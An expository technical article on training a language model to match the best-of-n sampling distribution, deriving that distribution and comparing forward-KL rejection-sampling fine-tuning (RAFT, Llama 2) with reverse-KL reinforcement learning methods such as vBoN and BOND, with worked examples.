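# Divergence objectives for training a language model to match a best-of-n distribution

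## Best-of-n sampling and the distribution to be matched

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing it. For each prompt, the system draws n responses independently, scores each with a second model, and returns the highest-scoring one. In *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-$N$*, Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) class it as a widely used form of test-time compute, meaning extra computation when the model answers rather than during training.

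For a fixed prompt, a language model is a probability distribution over responses, called a policy in reinforcement learning. The reference policy, π_ref, is the fixed model that generates the n candidates, usually one already fine-tuned on example responses. The reward model scores the candidates; it takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that is higher for preferable responses. Developers commonly fit it to records of which of two responses people preferred, but for mathematics or code it may measure correctness instead. Scores fitted to preferences are meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt, so equal scores on two prompts need not mean equal quality. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it compares only responses to the same prompt.

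Best-of-n sampling is appealingly simple. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes it as using the reward model to rerank outputs, which works with almost any model. The survey also warns that if the reward model is flawed, picking the top-scoring response can make matters worse, since that response may be the one that best exploits the flaw. This risk is somewhat limited because best-of-n only returns responses that the reference policy produced. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, its ability to find a rare exploit therefore depends on the exploit's probability under that policy and on the number of draws.

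The main drawback of best-of-n sampling is that producing n responses takes about n times the computation of producing one, and the user sees only one of them. Running the draws in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation. Jacobson and colleagues explain that even the wait can grow, because a batch finishes only when its longest response does and some draws queue on a busy server. The gains also shrink as n grows. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that a best-of-n response beats a single reference response at most n/(n+1) of the time when scored by the reward model, counting a tie as half a win. That limit is 89% for n = 8 and 94% for n = 16, so going from 8 to 16 draws doubles the computation and raises the limit by about five percentage points.

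The extra computation that best-of-n sampling requires can instead be done once, during training. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (vBoN; Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) and *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) both fine-tune a policy π so that a single draw from it behaves like the best of n draws from π_ref. Both methods need an expression for the distribution of that best draw, the best-of-n distribution π_BoN, and a measure of how far π is from it. They use the same expression but different measures.

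### The probability of each response

Let F(y) be the probability that a response sampled from π_ref scores strictly lower than y, and suppose for now that no two responses have the same score. Best-of-n returns y when y is among the n samples and none of them scores higher.

Start with the chance that all n draws score no higher than y. A single draw does so with probability F(y) + π_ref(y), and the draws are independent, so the answer is (F(y) + π_ref(y))^n. This includes the unwanted cases in which y never came up and every draw scored strictly lower, which have probability F(y)^n. Subtracting them leaves

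π_BoN(y) = (F(y) + π_ref(y))^n − F(y)^n.

Amini and colleagues prove the formula this way. Beirami and colleagues give a more pictorial proof. They place the responses end to end on a line from 0 to 1, worst on the left, each with a length equal to its probability. Drawing a response is then the same as picking a random point on the line, and best-of-n keeps the rightmost of n points. The rightmost point lies at or below a position τ with probability τ^n, so the probability that it lands in y's segment is the value of τ^n at the segment's right end minus its value at the left end.

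The right-hand end of that stretch is the reward quantile u, the share of reference responses to the same prompt that score no higher than y. Without ties, u = F(y) + π_ref(y), and the formula simplifies to u^n − F(y)^n.

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A to D, ranked from worst to best and equally likely under π_ref, and n = 4.

| Response | π_ref | F | u | u⁴ − F⁴ | π_BoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
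| A (worst) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1/256 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 15/256 | 0.059 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 65/256 | 0.254 |
| D (best) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 175/256 | 0.684 |

Best-of-4 sampling returns response A only if all four draws are A. It returns D whenever D is drawn at least once, which happens about 68% of the time. The probability of returning C is almost the same as in a single draw.

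Sessa and colleagues arrive at an equivalent expression by asking at which draw y first appears. If it first appears at draw i, the i − 1 draws before it must score strictly lower and the n − i draws after it must score no higher. Adding up over i gives

π_BoN(y) = π_ref(y) · u^(n−1) · [1 + F/u + (F/u)² + … + (F/u)^(n−1)].

The factor u^(n−1) penalizes poor responses, exponentially more so as n grows. The bracket corrects for repeated draws of the same response and always lies between 1 and n. For A, the factor is 1/64 and the bracket is 1. For D, the factor is 1, so there is no penalty, and the bracket is 2.73. Multiplying this by 0.25 gives the 0.684 in the table.

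Both forms of the expression depend on the reward only through the ranking of responses, so applying any strictly increasing function to the scores, such as doubling them, leaves π_BoN unchanged. In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) start from the same formula, but they train a model that will still draw N responses when in use. They aim to make training account for the later selection, whereas distillation tries to remove the selection step.

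### Ties

Real reward models sometimes give two responses the same score, so the formula needs a rule for breaking ties. Amini and colleagues break them with a fixed order on all strings, such as alphabetical order. Sessa and colleagues likewise allow any strict ordering. With such a rule, the derivation above still holds, provided that F(y) counts every response ranked below y, including tied responses that the rule ranks lower.

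The alternative is to pick at random among the tied winners, the convention in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, work out the exact distribution for this case. Let F be the chance of scoring strictly below the tied score and u the chance of scoring at or below it. Each tied response then has its reference probability multiplied by

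(u^n − F^n) / (u − F).

So the tied group as a whole wins as often as before, and its members share the winnings in proportion to their reference probabilities.

The two rules can produce very different targets. Suppose C and D in the example had equal scores. A fixed order that puts D first would keep their best-of-4 probabilities at 0.254 and 0.684, while random tie-breaking would give each 0.469. A policy trained towards the first target would learn to favour D over C for reasons unrelated to quality. The choice of rule hardly matters when scores are finely graded, because ties are rare. With a pass-or-fail reward, nearly everything is a tie, and random tie-breaking gives the more sensible target because it preserves the reference policy's proportions among passing responses.

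### The continuous approximation

The exact formula is awkward to use in a loss, because it needs both F and the probability of the individual response. For long text a simpler version is usually good enough. Expanding (F + π_ref)^n − F^n gives a leading term, n·F^(n−1)·π_ref, followed by terms in the square and higher powers of π_ref. Those later terms account for drawing the same response twice or more. When each response is very improbable they almost vanish, F and u become nearly equal, and

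π_BoN(y) ≈ n · u^(n−1) · π_ref(y).

This is the standard formula for the maximum of n continuous random variables. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, give the simplest case, in which a response is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and larger numbers have higher reward. The best of n then has density n·y^(n−1). The general case reduces to this one because, when the reward is continuous, the reward quantile of a reference response is also uniform between 0 and 1, however the original scores are distributed.

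Best-of-n multiplies the reference probability of a response by n·u^(n−1). For n = 4, this factor is about 0.004 at the tenth percentile, 0.5 at the median and 2.9 at the ninetieth percentile, and it passes 1 at about the sixty-third. The factor never exceeds n, and the same limit holds for the exact formula, so best-of-n cannot make any response more than n times as likely as it is under the reference model.

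The approximation fails badly on the four-response example. It gives the responses 0.016, 0.125, 0.422 and 1, which add up to 1.56, so they are not a probability distribution. Each response has a one-in-four chance of being drawn, so repeated draws are common. Repeats are less common in open-ended text, and when Sessa and colleagues trained on real text, they found that their correction bracket did not play a significant role.

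### Two directions of KL divergence

The usual measure of how far one distribution P lies from another, Q, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y)).

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average, over responses drawn from P, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under P to its probability under Q. It is never negative and equals zero only when P and Q are the same. It is not symmetric, because swapping P and Q means averaging over responses drawn from Q instead.

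With π as the policy in training, there are two divergences to choose from.

Forward KL = KL(π_BoN‖π), the average of log π_BoN(y) − log π(y) over responses from the best-of-n distribution.

Reverse KL = KL(π‖π_BoN), the average of log π(y) − log π_BoN(y) over responses from the policy.

To estimate the forward KL, a developer has to run best-of-n, drawing and scoring n responses for each one selected. Reducing it amounts to supervised training on the selected responses. To estimate the reverse KL, the developer samples responses from the policy and uses the formulas above to calculate how probable each would be under π_BoN. Reducing it amounts to reinforcement learning with the logarithm of the reward quantile as the reward.

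The names of the divergences vary between papers, so the order of the two arguments is a safer guide. The vBoN and BOND papers both use "backward KL" for the reverse KL. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses "Forward KL" for KL(π_ref‖π_BoN), which by the definitions above is a reverse KL with π_ref in place of the policy.

Both divergences are zero only when π = π_BoN, so a policy that can represent the target would match it under either loss if the loss were fully minimized. In practice, training starts away from the target and stops before reaching it, so the two losses can produce different policies.

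### The distances at the start of training

Training normally starts with π as a copy of π_ref, so both starting distances follow from the weight n·u^(n−1). The logarithm of that weight is log n + (n−1)·log u, so calculating each distance requires only the average of log u.

For the forward KL the average runs over best-of-n responses, whose quantiles have density n·u^(n−1). The average of log u under that density is −1/n, which gives

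KL(π_BoN‖π_ref) = log n − (n−1)/n.

For the reverse KL the average runs over reference responses, whose quantiles are uniform. The average of log u is then −1, the sign of the whole expression flips, and

KL(π_ref‖π_BoN) = (n−1) − log n.

The table sets these values beside the exact ones for a prompt with four equally likely responses.

| n | Forward KL, continuous | Reverse KL, continuous | Forward KL, four responses | Reverse KL, four responses |
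|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.59 | 1.15 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 4.92 | 1.04 | 3.39 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 12.2 | 1.33 | 8.1 |

The forward KL grows like log n, while the reverse KL grows almost linearly in n. The reverse KL grows faster because an untrained policy still produces poor responses at the old rate, while best-of-n almost never does, and each of these responses adds a large term to the average. At n = 16, a response at the tenth percentile adds a term of about 32 whenever the policy produces it. No single response can add more than log n to the forward KL, because best-of-n raises a response's probability by at most a factor of n. The four-response example shows the same pattern. At n = 4, the worst response, A, accounts for 1.04 of the reverse KL's total of 1.15. In the forward KL, D contributes 0.69 and the other three together subtract about 0.10,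 for a total of 0.59.

In every row the four-response values are lower than the continuous ones, and this holds in general. Many papers had quoted log n − (n−1)/n as the exact divergence of best-of-n from its reference policy, but Beirami and colleagues showed that for discrete text it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better one every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without bound as n increases.

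Mroueh extends the bound to a wider class of rewards and to other divergences, including the reverse KL, by a different argument. This argument can again be pictured with random points on a line from 0 to 1. The continuous formulas give the divergence between the distributions of two points' positions, where one point is chosen by best-of-n and the other is a single random draw. Turning positions into responses merges stretches of the line into single outcomes, which can never increase a KL divergence. The formulas are exact when nothing merges, which requires a continuous reward that takes a different value for every response.

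The formula for the forward distance is an upper bound, and how much it overstates the distance depends on how concentrated the reference policy is. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no response has probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ. At n = 16, the error is therefore below 0.01 if every response has a probability under about 1 in 50,000. A paragraph of free text should easily meet that condition, but a short factual answer will not. When Beirami and colleagues tested the language model Gemma 9B on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the bound was already loose at n of about 20.

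On prompts like these, the two directions also behave differently as n grows. With four equally likely responses, the forward distance can never exceed log 4, about 1.39, because best-of-n can at most put all its probability on D. The reverse distance grows without limit, by roughly 0.6 with each further draw, because the target probabilities of A, B and C shrink towards zero while the untrained policy still produces one of them three times in four.

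## Forward KL: supervised training on the selected responses

Minimizing the forward KL is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with best-of-n winners in place of human-written examples. To see why, split the logarithm in the definition:

KL(π_BoN‖π) = Σ_y π_BoN(y) · log π_BoN(y) − Σ_y π_BoN(y) · log π(y).

The first sum is minus the entropy of the best-of-n distribution, a measure of how spread out that distribution is. It depends only on the reference policy, the reward model and n, which stay fixed during training. Training therefore changes only the second part, the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log π(y) over best-of-n responses. Reducing the divergence means raising the average log-probability the policy gives these responses, which is maximum-likelihood training. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, make the same argument for responses that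 pass a verifier, a program or model that marks answers right or wrong.

The gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is

∇KL(π_BoN‖π) = −E_{y∼π_BoN}[∇ log π(y)].

Minimizing the forward KL requires only samples from π_BoN. For each prompt, the developer runs best-of-n on π_ref and takes a gradient step that raises the log-probability of the selected response under π. The developer doesn't need the value of π_BoN(y), and so never has to estimate a reward quantile.

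For a language model, log π(y) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes, the loss is the same as in instruction tuning, so existing training code works unchanged.

In the example with four equally likely responses and n = 4, the loss starts at log 4 = 1.386. Subtracting the target's entropy of 0.796 gives the starting forward KL of 0.59 from the earlier table. A policy that matched π_BoN would still have a loss of 0.796, so the loss alone is not enough to tell how far the policy has to go. On a finite set of winners, the policy can lower the training loss below 0.796 by memorizing them, but this moves it away from π_BoN.

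In the same example, suppose the policy assigns each response an adjustable score and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates them and rescales the results to sum to one. The gradient of the loss with respect to y's score is π(y) − π_BoN(y). The first gradient step therefore raises D's score in proportion to 0.434, lowers A's and B's in proportion to 0.246 and 0.191, and barely changes C's. A and B lose probability because D gains and the total is fixed; the loss contains no term that penalizes poor responses.

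### What the loss leaves out

With n = 16, the developer generates and scores sixteen responses per prompt and discards fifteen. The training set does not record whether a discarded response was nearly as good as the winner or much worse. In a real network, raising the winner's probability takes probability from the other responses, both good and bad, and which ones lose most depends on how the network generalizes.

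*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) addresses this waste in training coding agents, where the standard filter discards every attempt that fails the final tests. On complex tasks, these failed attempts can be a large part of the data. The method keeps them and weights each step within them separately. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* (2025) instead adds a penalty, −log(1 − p), for each incorrect response, where p is the average probability the model gives to the response's tokens.

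The size of the reward margin also has no effect on the loss, so a winner that barely beats the runner-up contributes exactly as much as one that beats it easily. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, count this as an advantage because ranking is insensitive to the scale of the reward, and hypothesize that it also makes training more robust to noise in the reward model. However, some training is wasted on prompts where all n candidates are about equally good, because the winner is then close to a random draw from π_ref. At the start of training, the gradient from such draws averages to zero, so these prompts add noise without pushing the policy in a wrong direction.

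The margin can be restored, but this changes the target. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs* weights each response by exp(A/τ), where A is its reward relative to the other responses in the group and τ is a temperature. Ignoring the adjustment for length, with many responses per prompt this amounts to fitting a distribution proportional to exp(A/τ) times the distribution of the model that generated the responses. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a target of this form, which differs from π_BoN.

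Most seriously, the loss does not depend on what the policy itself generates. Suppose a policy matches π_BoN except that one time in a hundred it produces something π_ref never would. The forward KL is then −log 0.99, about 0.01, whether that output is harmless or disastrous, because the reward model never scores it.

### What mode-covering covers

Researchers describe the forward KL as mode-covering (Dai and Du write "mass-covering"), where a mode is a region of high probability. The term −log π(y) becomes very large when the policy almost never returns a response y that best-of-n returns fairly often. For example, a policy could match the four-response target except that it gives C a one-in-a-million chance and divides the rest of C's probability among the other responses in proportion to their probabilities. Its forward KL is 2.94, although it still returns the best response most of the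 time.

If the policy underweights A in the same way, the forward KL is only 0.028, because best-of-4 almost never returns A. The policy only has to cover the responses that selection keeps, which can be far fewer than those π_ref can generate. With n = 4, about 94% of winners come from the upper half of the reference responses by reward. With n = 16, only one winner in 65,536 comes from the lower half, and a typical training set may not contain any. If the reward model scores long answers higher, the policy learns to cover a range of mostly long answers.

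Forward KL preserves variety among responses that the reward model scores equally. If two phrasings have the same reward quantile, best-of-n multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and forward KL penalizes a policy that drops either one.

Coverage has a drawback when the policy cannot match the target exactly. Dai and Du explain that the policy then spreads its probability over all the successful solutions in the training data and may also give some to responses that fail. This may be one reason forward KL lagged behind in reward quantile when Sessa and colleagues trained summarization models with different divergences.

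### Weighting responses by rank

The basic procedure trains on one response out of every n, but a developer can get more from the same samples. Suppose there are K = 8 responses to a prompt and the target is best-of-4. Training on the best of all eight would target the best-of-8 distribution instead. Splitting the eight into two groups of four and training on both winners is correct, but the split is arbitrary, and a different one might give different winners.

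The solution is to average over every possible group. Sort the responses from worst to best, so that j = 1 is the worst and j = K the best. The response of rank j wins a group of n exactly when the other n − 1 members all come from the j − 1 responses below it. There are C(j−1, n−1) such groups, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and C(K, n) groups in all. The weight of the response is therefore

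w_j = C(j−1, n−1) / C(K, n),

and the loss for the prompt is −Σ_j w_j · log π(y_j). For K = 8 and n = 4:

| Place from the top | Groups won, out of 70 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.286 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.143 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.014 |
| 6 to 8 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom three get no weight because each has fewer than three responses ranked below it, so it can't be the best in a group of four. Each group is a fair run of best-of-4, so the average over all groups has the right expected value. It also has lower variance than the two-group method because it doesn't depend on one random split. The variance falls by about 22% for the winners' average reward quantile and by about 29% for a property unrelated to the reward. The developer generates the same number of responses but trains on five per prompt instead of two.

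This estimator was developed for evaluation. An appendix to *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a model that answers questions by browsing the web, derives it to predict how people would rate best-of-n answers. The WebGPT researchers ranked answers with one reward model and averaged the scores of a second, trained on separate data, because the first model's scores would be too high for the answers it had selected. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) uses the same weights, with ranks counted from the best, to estimate how often the top-ranked answer is correct. The derivation holds for any quantity averaged over best-of-n responses, including −log π(y), so the same weights can be used in training. *OrderGrad* (2026) extends averaging over subsets to reinforcement learning, for objectives built from the ranked rewards in a sample.

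When K = n, the highest-scoring response gets all the weight, and the method reduces to the basic procedure. As K grows, K times a response's weight approaches n·u^(n−1), the continuous factor by which best-of-n multiplies reference probabilities. The same pool of responses can also be used for every n up to K, as OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* notes for evaluation. In training, this lets a developer compare targets for several values of n without generating more responses.

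This saving is limited because a larger n concentrates the weight on fewer responses. For a large pool, the average of the squared factor is n²/(2n−1), so the effective sample size is roughly (2n−1)/n² of the pool's actual size, or 44% at n = 4 and 12% at n = 16. Ousherovitch and Tewari, who use nearly the same factor in reinforcement learning, note that for some selection strategies the gradient becomes noisier as the intended number of draws grows.

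Tied responses should each get the average of the weights for the ranks they occupy. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to breaking ties at random. The paper uses the estimator to plot best-of-N accuracy for image generators.

### RAFT, Llama 2 and later practice

Best-of-n was already a common way to select answers when developers began training on the selected responses. In April 2023, Dong and colleagues published RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) as a simpler alternative to proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. PPO typically keeps four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a critic that predicts future reward. RAFT generates, scores and trains in separate steps, so it can load one model at a time.

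Each stage of RAFT samples K responses per prompt from the current model, keeps the best one and fine-tunes on the resulting set. In their language experiments, Dong and colleagues started from a LLaMA-7B model that had been fine-tuned on a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward model matched the human choice on about 75% of held-out comparisons, so some selected responses were probably not the ones people would have chosen. RAFT can also subtract a KL penalty from each response's reward before ranking. This changes which response is selected, and therefore the target, but not the form of the training loss.

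*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, describes the same method under the name rejection sampling fine-tuning. Meta used it alone for the first four of five successive versions and added PPO for the fifth. The report treats the gap between the highest and the median reward among the samples as the potential gain from training on the best one. This gap widens with more samples because the maximum rises while the median stays the same.

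Meta sampled only from its largest model, which had 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on the responses selected from those samples. This is possible because training with the forward KL requires only samples from the target, so the model being trained does not have to start from π_ref. For a model that had already been through this training, the best sampling temperature was 1.2 to 1.3 when drawing between 10 and 100 responses. A higher temperature makes the responses more varied, but it also changes π_ref and therefore the distribution the policy learns to match.

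Neither paper presents its method as minimizing a divergence. Sessa and colleagues supplied that reading later, when they classed both as forward KL minimization.

The method is still in use. *OpenRLHF* (2024), an open-source training framework, includes it as a standard feature, and *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies RAFT to models that reason step by step. According to the survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025), developers of reasoning models also sample from a model trained with reinforcement learning, filter the outputs and mix them into a supervised dataset, often of around 800,000 examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls rejection sampling "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in preference fine-tuning.

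The name covers two procedures, which causes part of the confusion. Best-of-n keeps exactly one response per prompt, while a filter keeps every response that passes a test. Dai and Du point out that pooling the filtered responses gives each prompt a weight equal to its pass rate. With four draws per prompt, a problem the model solves 90% of the time supplies 3.6 training examples on average, and one it solves 10% of the time supplies 0.4. Best-of-4 gives both problems equal weight, but on the harder one all four draws fail 66% of the time, and the policy then trains on a wrong answer. Many developers combine the two procedures by using best-of-n and discarding prompts on which the selected response fails.

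### One round or several

A developer can sample every candidate from a fixed π_ref and train once. The target stays the same throughout, and the policy that minimizes the loss is exactly as good as best-of-n. RAFT and Llama 2 instead repeat the process, sampling from the latest model each time, so the target for each new round is the best-of-n distribution of the policy that the previous round produced.

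If every round matched its target exactly, M rounds would give best-of-n^M, as Sessa and colleagues observe, because the best of n draws from a best-of-n distribution has the same distribution as the best of n² draws from the original. Three rounds with n = 4 would match best-of-64 with 12 draws per prompt instead of 64. In the four-response example, the probability of D would rise from 25% to 68% after one round and 99% after two. In practice, rounds fall short of their targets, and the errors carry over because the next round samples from the imperfect model. Still, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that, when training on best-of-32 winners, repeated rounds were far more sample-efficient than always sampling from the starting model.

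Repeating the sampling and training also partly makes up for the fact that the loss is not computed on the current policy's own outputs. If one round leaves the policy prone to an error, the next round's candidates will sometimes contain it, and the reward model can filter them out. *Llama 2* notes that repeated updates narrow the difference between rejection sampling and PPO for a similar reason, because in both methods the training samples then come from a model that has already learned from earlier ones.

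No fixed divergence describes the whole sequence, so its end point needs separate analysis. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study a softer version, in which a response with reward r wins with probability proportional to e^r among K candidates. They assume that the model can represent any distribution and fits each round's target perfectly. The average of e^r then rises in every round by at least

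((K−1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^(r*),

where r* is the highest attainable reward. Progress is guaranteed as long as the responses differ in reward, and it continues until the variance is gone. If the starting model gives the top-scoring responses some probability, the process ends with only those responses, in their original proportions, and everything else the model could say has disappeared.

Ferbach and colleagues also analyze a remedy, mixing data from a reference distribution into every round. If λ is the ratio of selected data to reference data, the reference makes up a share 1/(1+λ) of the target. KL(π_ref‖π) therefore cannot exceed log(1+λ), or 0.69 when the two are mixed equally, after any number of rounds. The average of e^r still ends up higher than under the reference, but it no longer reaches the maximum.

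Meta arrived at a related fix by trial and error. The third version of its Llama 2 chat model, trained only on the best samples from the second, was worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then began adding the best samples from all earlier rounds to the training set, which made the target a mixture of the latest selection and older, milder ones. *Llama 2* reports considerable improvement but gives no figures, and its evidence for the original problem is a qualitative reading of the outputs.

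## Reverse KL: reinforcement learning with a log-quantile reward

Minimizing the reverse KL is a form of reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, each response earns a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. To see why the reward here is log u, take the continuous case, in which log π_BoN(y) = log n + (n−1)·log u + log π_ref(y). Substituting this into the definition of the reverse KL gives

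KL(π‖π_BoN) = KL(π‖π_ref) − (n−1)·E_π[log u] − log n.

The first term grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy, the second shrinks as the policy's responses rise in reward quantile, and the third is constant. If π = π_ref, the average of log u is −1 and the formula gives (n−1) − log n, the starting distance in the earlier table. If π = π_BoN, the divergence is zero.

Dividing by n−1 and reversing the sign turns this into something to maximize:

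E_π[log u] − (1/(n−1))·KL(π‖π_ref).

Ordinary reinforcement learning from a reward model maximizes E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), where r is the reward model's score and β is the KL penalty coefficient. The reverse KL objective has the same form, with log u in place of r and 1/(n−1) in place of β. The coefficient is 1 for n = 2, 0.14 for n = 8 and 0.067 for n = 16. At n = 1 the coefficient is infinite and the policy stays at π_ref. As n grows the coefficient approaches zero, and in the limit the optimal policy returns only the highest-scoring responses.

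In this objective, n doesn't have to be a whole number. Amini and colleagues convert between n and the coefficient β with n = 1/β + 1, and some of their runs use β = 5, which corresponds to n = 1.2. In their summarization experiment, they describe vBoN as trained with n = 100 but list a coefficient of 0.05, which corresponds to n = 21. For n = 100, the coefficient would be about 0.010.

### The same divergence with a different target

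It would be easy to conclude that reverse KL is what separates vBoN from ordinary reinforcement learning, but both methods minimize one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, restates a known result: maximizing E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL from π to the distribution

π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Only the target differs between the two methods. With r = log u and β = 1/(n−1), the exponential becomes u^(n−1) and the target is π_BoN.

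The log-quantile reward also makes Z easy to calculate. Z is the average of exp(r/β) over reference responses, and for ordinary rewards a few rare, very high scores can dominate that average. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) calculates that if rewards follow a normal distribution and β = 0.1, a usable estimate would take about 10^40 samples. Reward quantiles of reference responses are uniform between 0 and 1, so with the reward log u, Z is the average of u^(n−1), which is exactly 1/n.

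Knowing Z allows a different kind of training. If the policy matched π_BoN, every response would satisfy

log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = log n + (n−1)·log u.

The developer can estimate the right-hand side separately for each response. Matrenok and colleagues train by regression on equations of this type, reducing the squared difference between the two sides. The responses can come from any source, including an existing dataset, whereas the reverse KL requires fresh samples from the policy. Their method normally uses u as the reward instead of log u, and treats best-of-n as a special case. The regression loss has the same minimum as the reverse KL when the policy can represent the target, but can lead to a different policy when the policy can't represent it.

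### The policy gradient

The policy appears twice in the reverse KL, E_π[log π(y) − log π_BoN(y)]: it determines which responses enter the average, and it also appears inside the logarithm. The second appearance adds nothing to the gradient. It contributes the average of ∇log π(y) over the policy's own responses, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. That leaves

∇KL(π‖π_BoN) = E_{y∼π}[∇log π(y) · (log π(y) − log π_BoN(y))].

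In the continuous case this equals

−(n−1)·E_{y∼π}[∇log π(y) · R(y)], where R(y) = log u − (1/(n−1))·(log π(y) − log π_ref(y)).

R(y) is the return, which is the reward minus a penalty for making the response more likely than it is under π_ref. Training follows the negative gradient, so it raises the probability of responses in proportion to their returns. This is the standard gradient used by REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient algorithm.

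Sessa and colleagues derive the gradient for the exact best-of-n distribution. The reward then has an additional term for repeated draws:

log u + (1/(n−1))·log[1 + F/u + (F/u)² + … + (F/u)^(n−1)].

One intermediate line in their appendix divides this reward by n−1 where the algebra multiplies by it, but their final formula is correct.

Since log u is never positive, at the start of training every return is zero or negative. A single update would therefore push down almost any response the policy happened to generate, and good responses would gain only because bad ones fell further. This works on average but makes individual updates noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the return:

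−(n−1)·E_{y∼π}[∇log π(y) · (R(y) − b)].

The baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as it does not depend on y, again because ∇log π(y) averages to zero. Sessa and colleagues use the average return of the other responses in the batch as the baseline. Responses with above-average returns then become more likely and the rest less likely.

In the example with four equally likely responses and n = 4, if the policy again turns adjustable scores into probabilities with a softmax, the first step changes the scores of A, B, C and D in proportion to −0.753, −0.076, +0.291 and +0.538. The largest change is to A, the worst response, while the first step under forward KL mostly raised the score of D, the best response, and left C's almost unchanged.

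### How vBoN works

Amini and colleagues start from the exact formula for π_BoN and maximize the negative of the reverse KL:

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[log Σ_{i=1}^{n} C(n, i)·F(y)^(n−i)·π_ref(y)^i] + H(π).

The sum equals π_BoN(y), and its i-th term is the probability that y comes up exactly i times in n draws and all the other draws score lower. H(π) is the policy's entropy, which rewards varied responses.

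A developer can calculate π_ref(y) directly by running the reference model on the response. F(y) would require a sum over all possible responses, so Amini and colleagues estimate it. For each prompt they draw M responses from π_ref and score them. The estimate is the share that score lower than y:

F̂(y) = (number of the M reference responses that score lower than y) / M.

The main experiments use M = 200. The estimate F̂ is unbiased, but its logarithm is too low on average because the logarithm is concave. This bias disappears as M grows.

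A response that scores below all M samples has F̂ = 0, so its log-quantile reward is minus infinity. The exact objective stays finite because its i = n term doesn't contain F, but the reward can still be very low. When F̂ = 0, only that term remains, and the reward is n·log π_ref(y), which is −5,000 for a summary with a reference log-probability of −50 and n = 100. In their summarization experiment, Amini and colleagues fit a smooth curve of the form −a·exp(−b·x) to the estimates of log F. The curve is finite everywhere, so it also prevents infinite rewards.

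During training, the policy generates one response per prompt in each batch, and the reward model scores it. Comparing this score with the stored scores of the M reference responses gives F̂, and PPO then updates the policy. PPO is a policy-gradient method like REINFORCE, but it limits how far each update can move the policy. It estimates the baseline with a trained critic.

The developer draws the M reference samples once, before training, and can reuse them in later runs with different settings. The number n appears only in the formula, so raising it from 8 to 512 requires no more samples, whereas forward KL requires generating more candidates for every winner as n grows. Sessa and colleagues point out that drawing the samples in advance becomes impractical with millions of prompts, and their J-BOND method uses only two samples per prompt.

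### The lower bound L

Amini and colleagues also derive a simpler objective that is never larger than J. They keep only the first term of the sum, n·F^(n−1)·π_ref, and then drop the factor n. Both steps can only make the logarithm smaller, so J(π) ≥ L(π), where

L(π) = (n−1)·E_π[log F] − KL(π‖π_ref).

"Variational Best-of-N Alignment" derives L to compare vBoN with ordinary reinforcement learning, and also trains policies on it. These policies performed very similarly to those trained on J.

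The continuous case explains why. There the terms for repeated draws vanish and F equals u, so dropping the factor n is the only step that changes the value:

J(π) = L(π) + log n.

The two objectives differ by a constant that does not depend on the policy, so they have the same gradient and optimum. Any difference between training runs must come from noise or from how far the text departs from the continuous case.

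When individual responses are probable, the objectives can differ a great deal. The table compares the optimal policies for the four-response example with n = 4. The third column shows the optimal policy when log u replaces log F in L.

| Response | Exact objective J | With log u | Bound L, with log F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (worst) | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0 |
| B | 0.059 | 0.080 | 0.028 |
| C | 0.254 | 0.270 | 0.222 |
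| D (best) | 0.684 | 0.640 | 0.750 |

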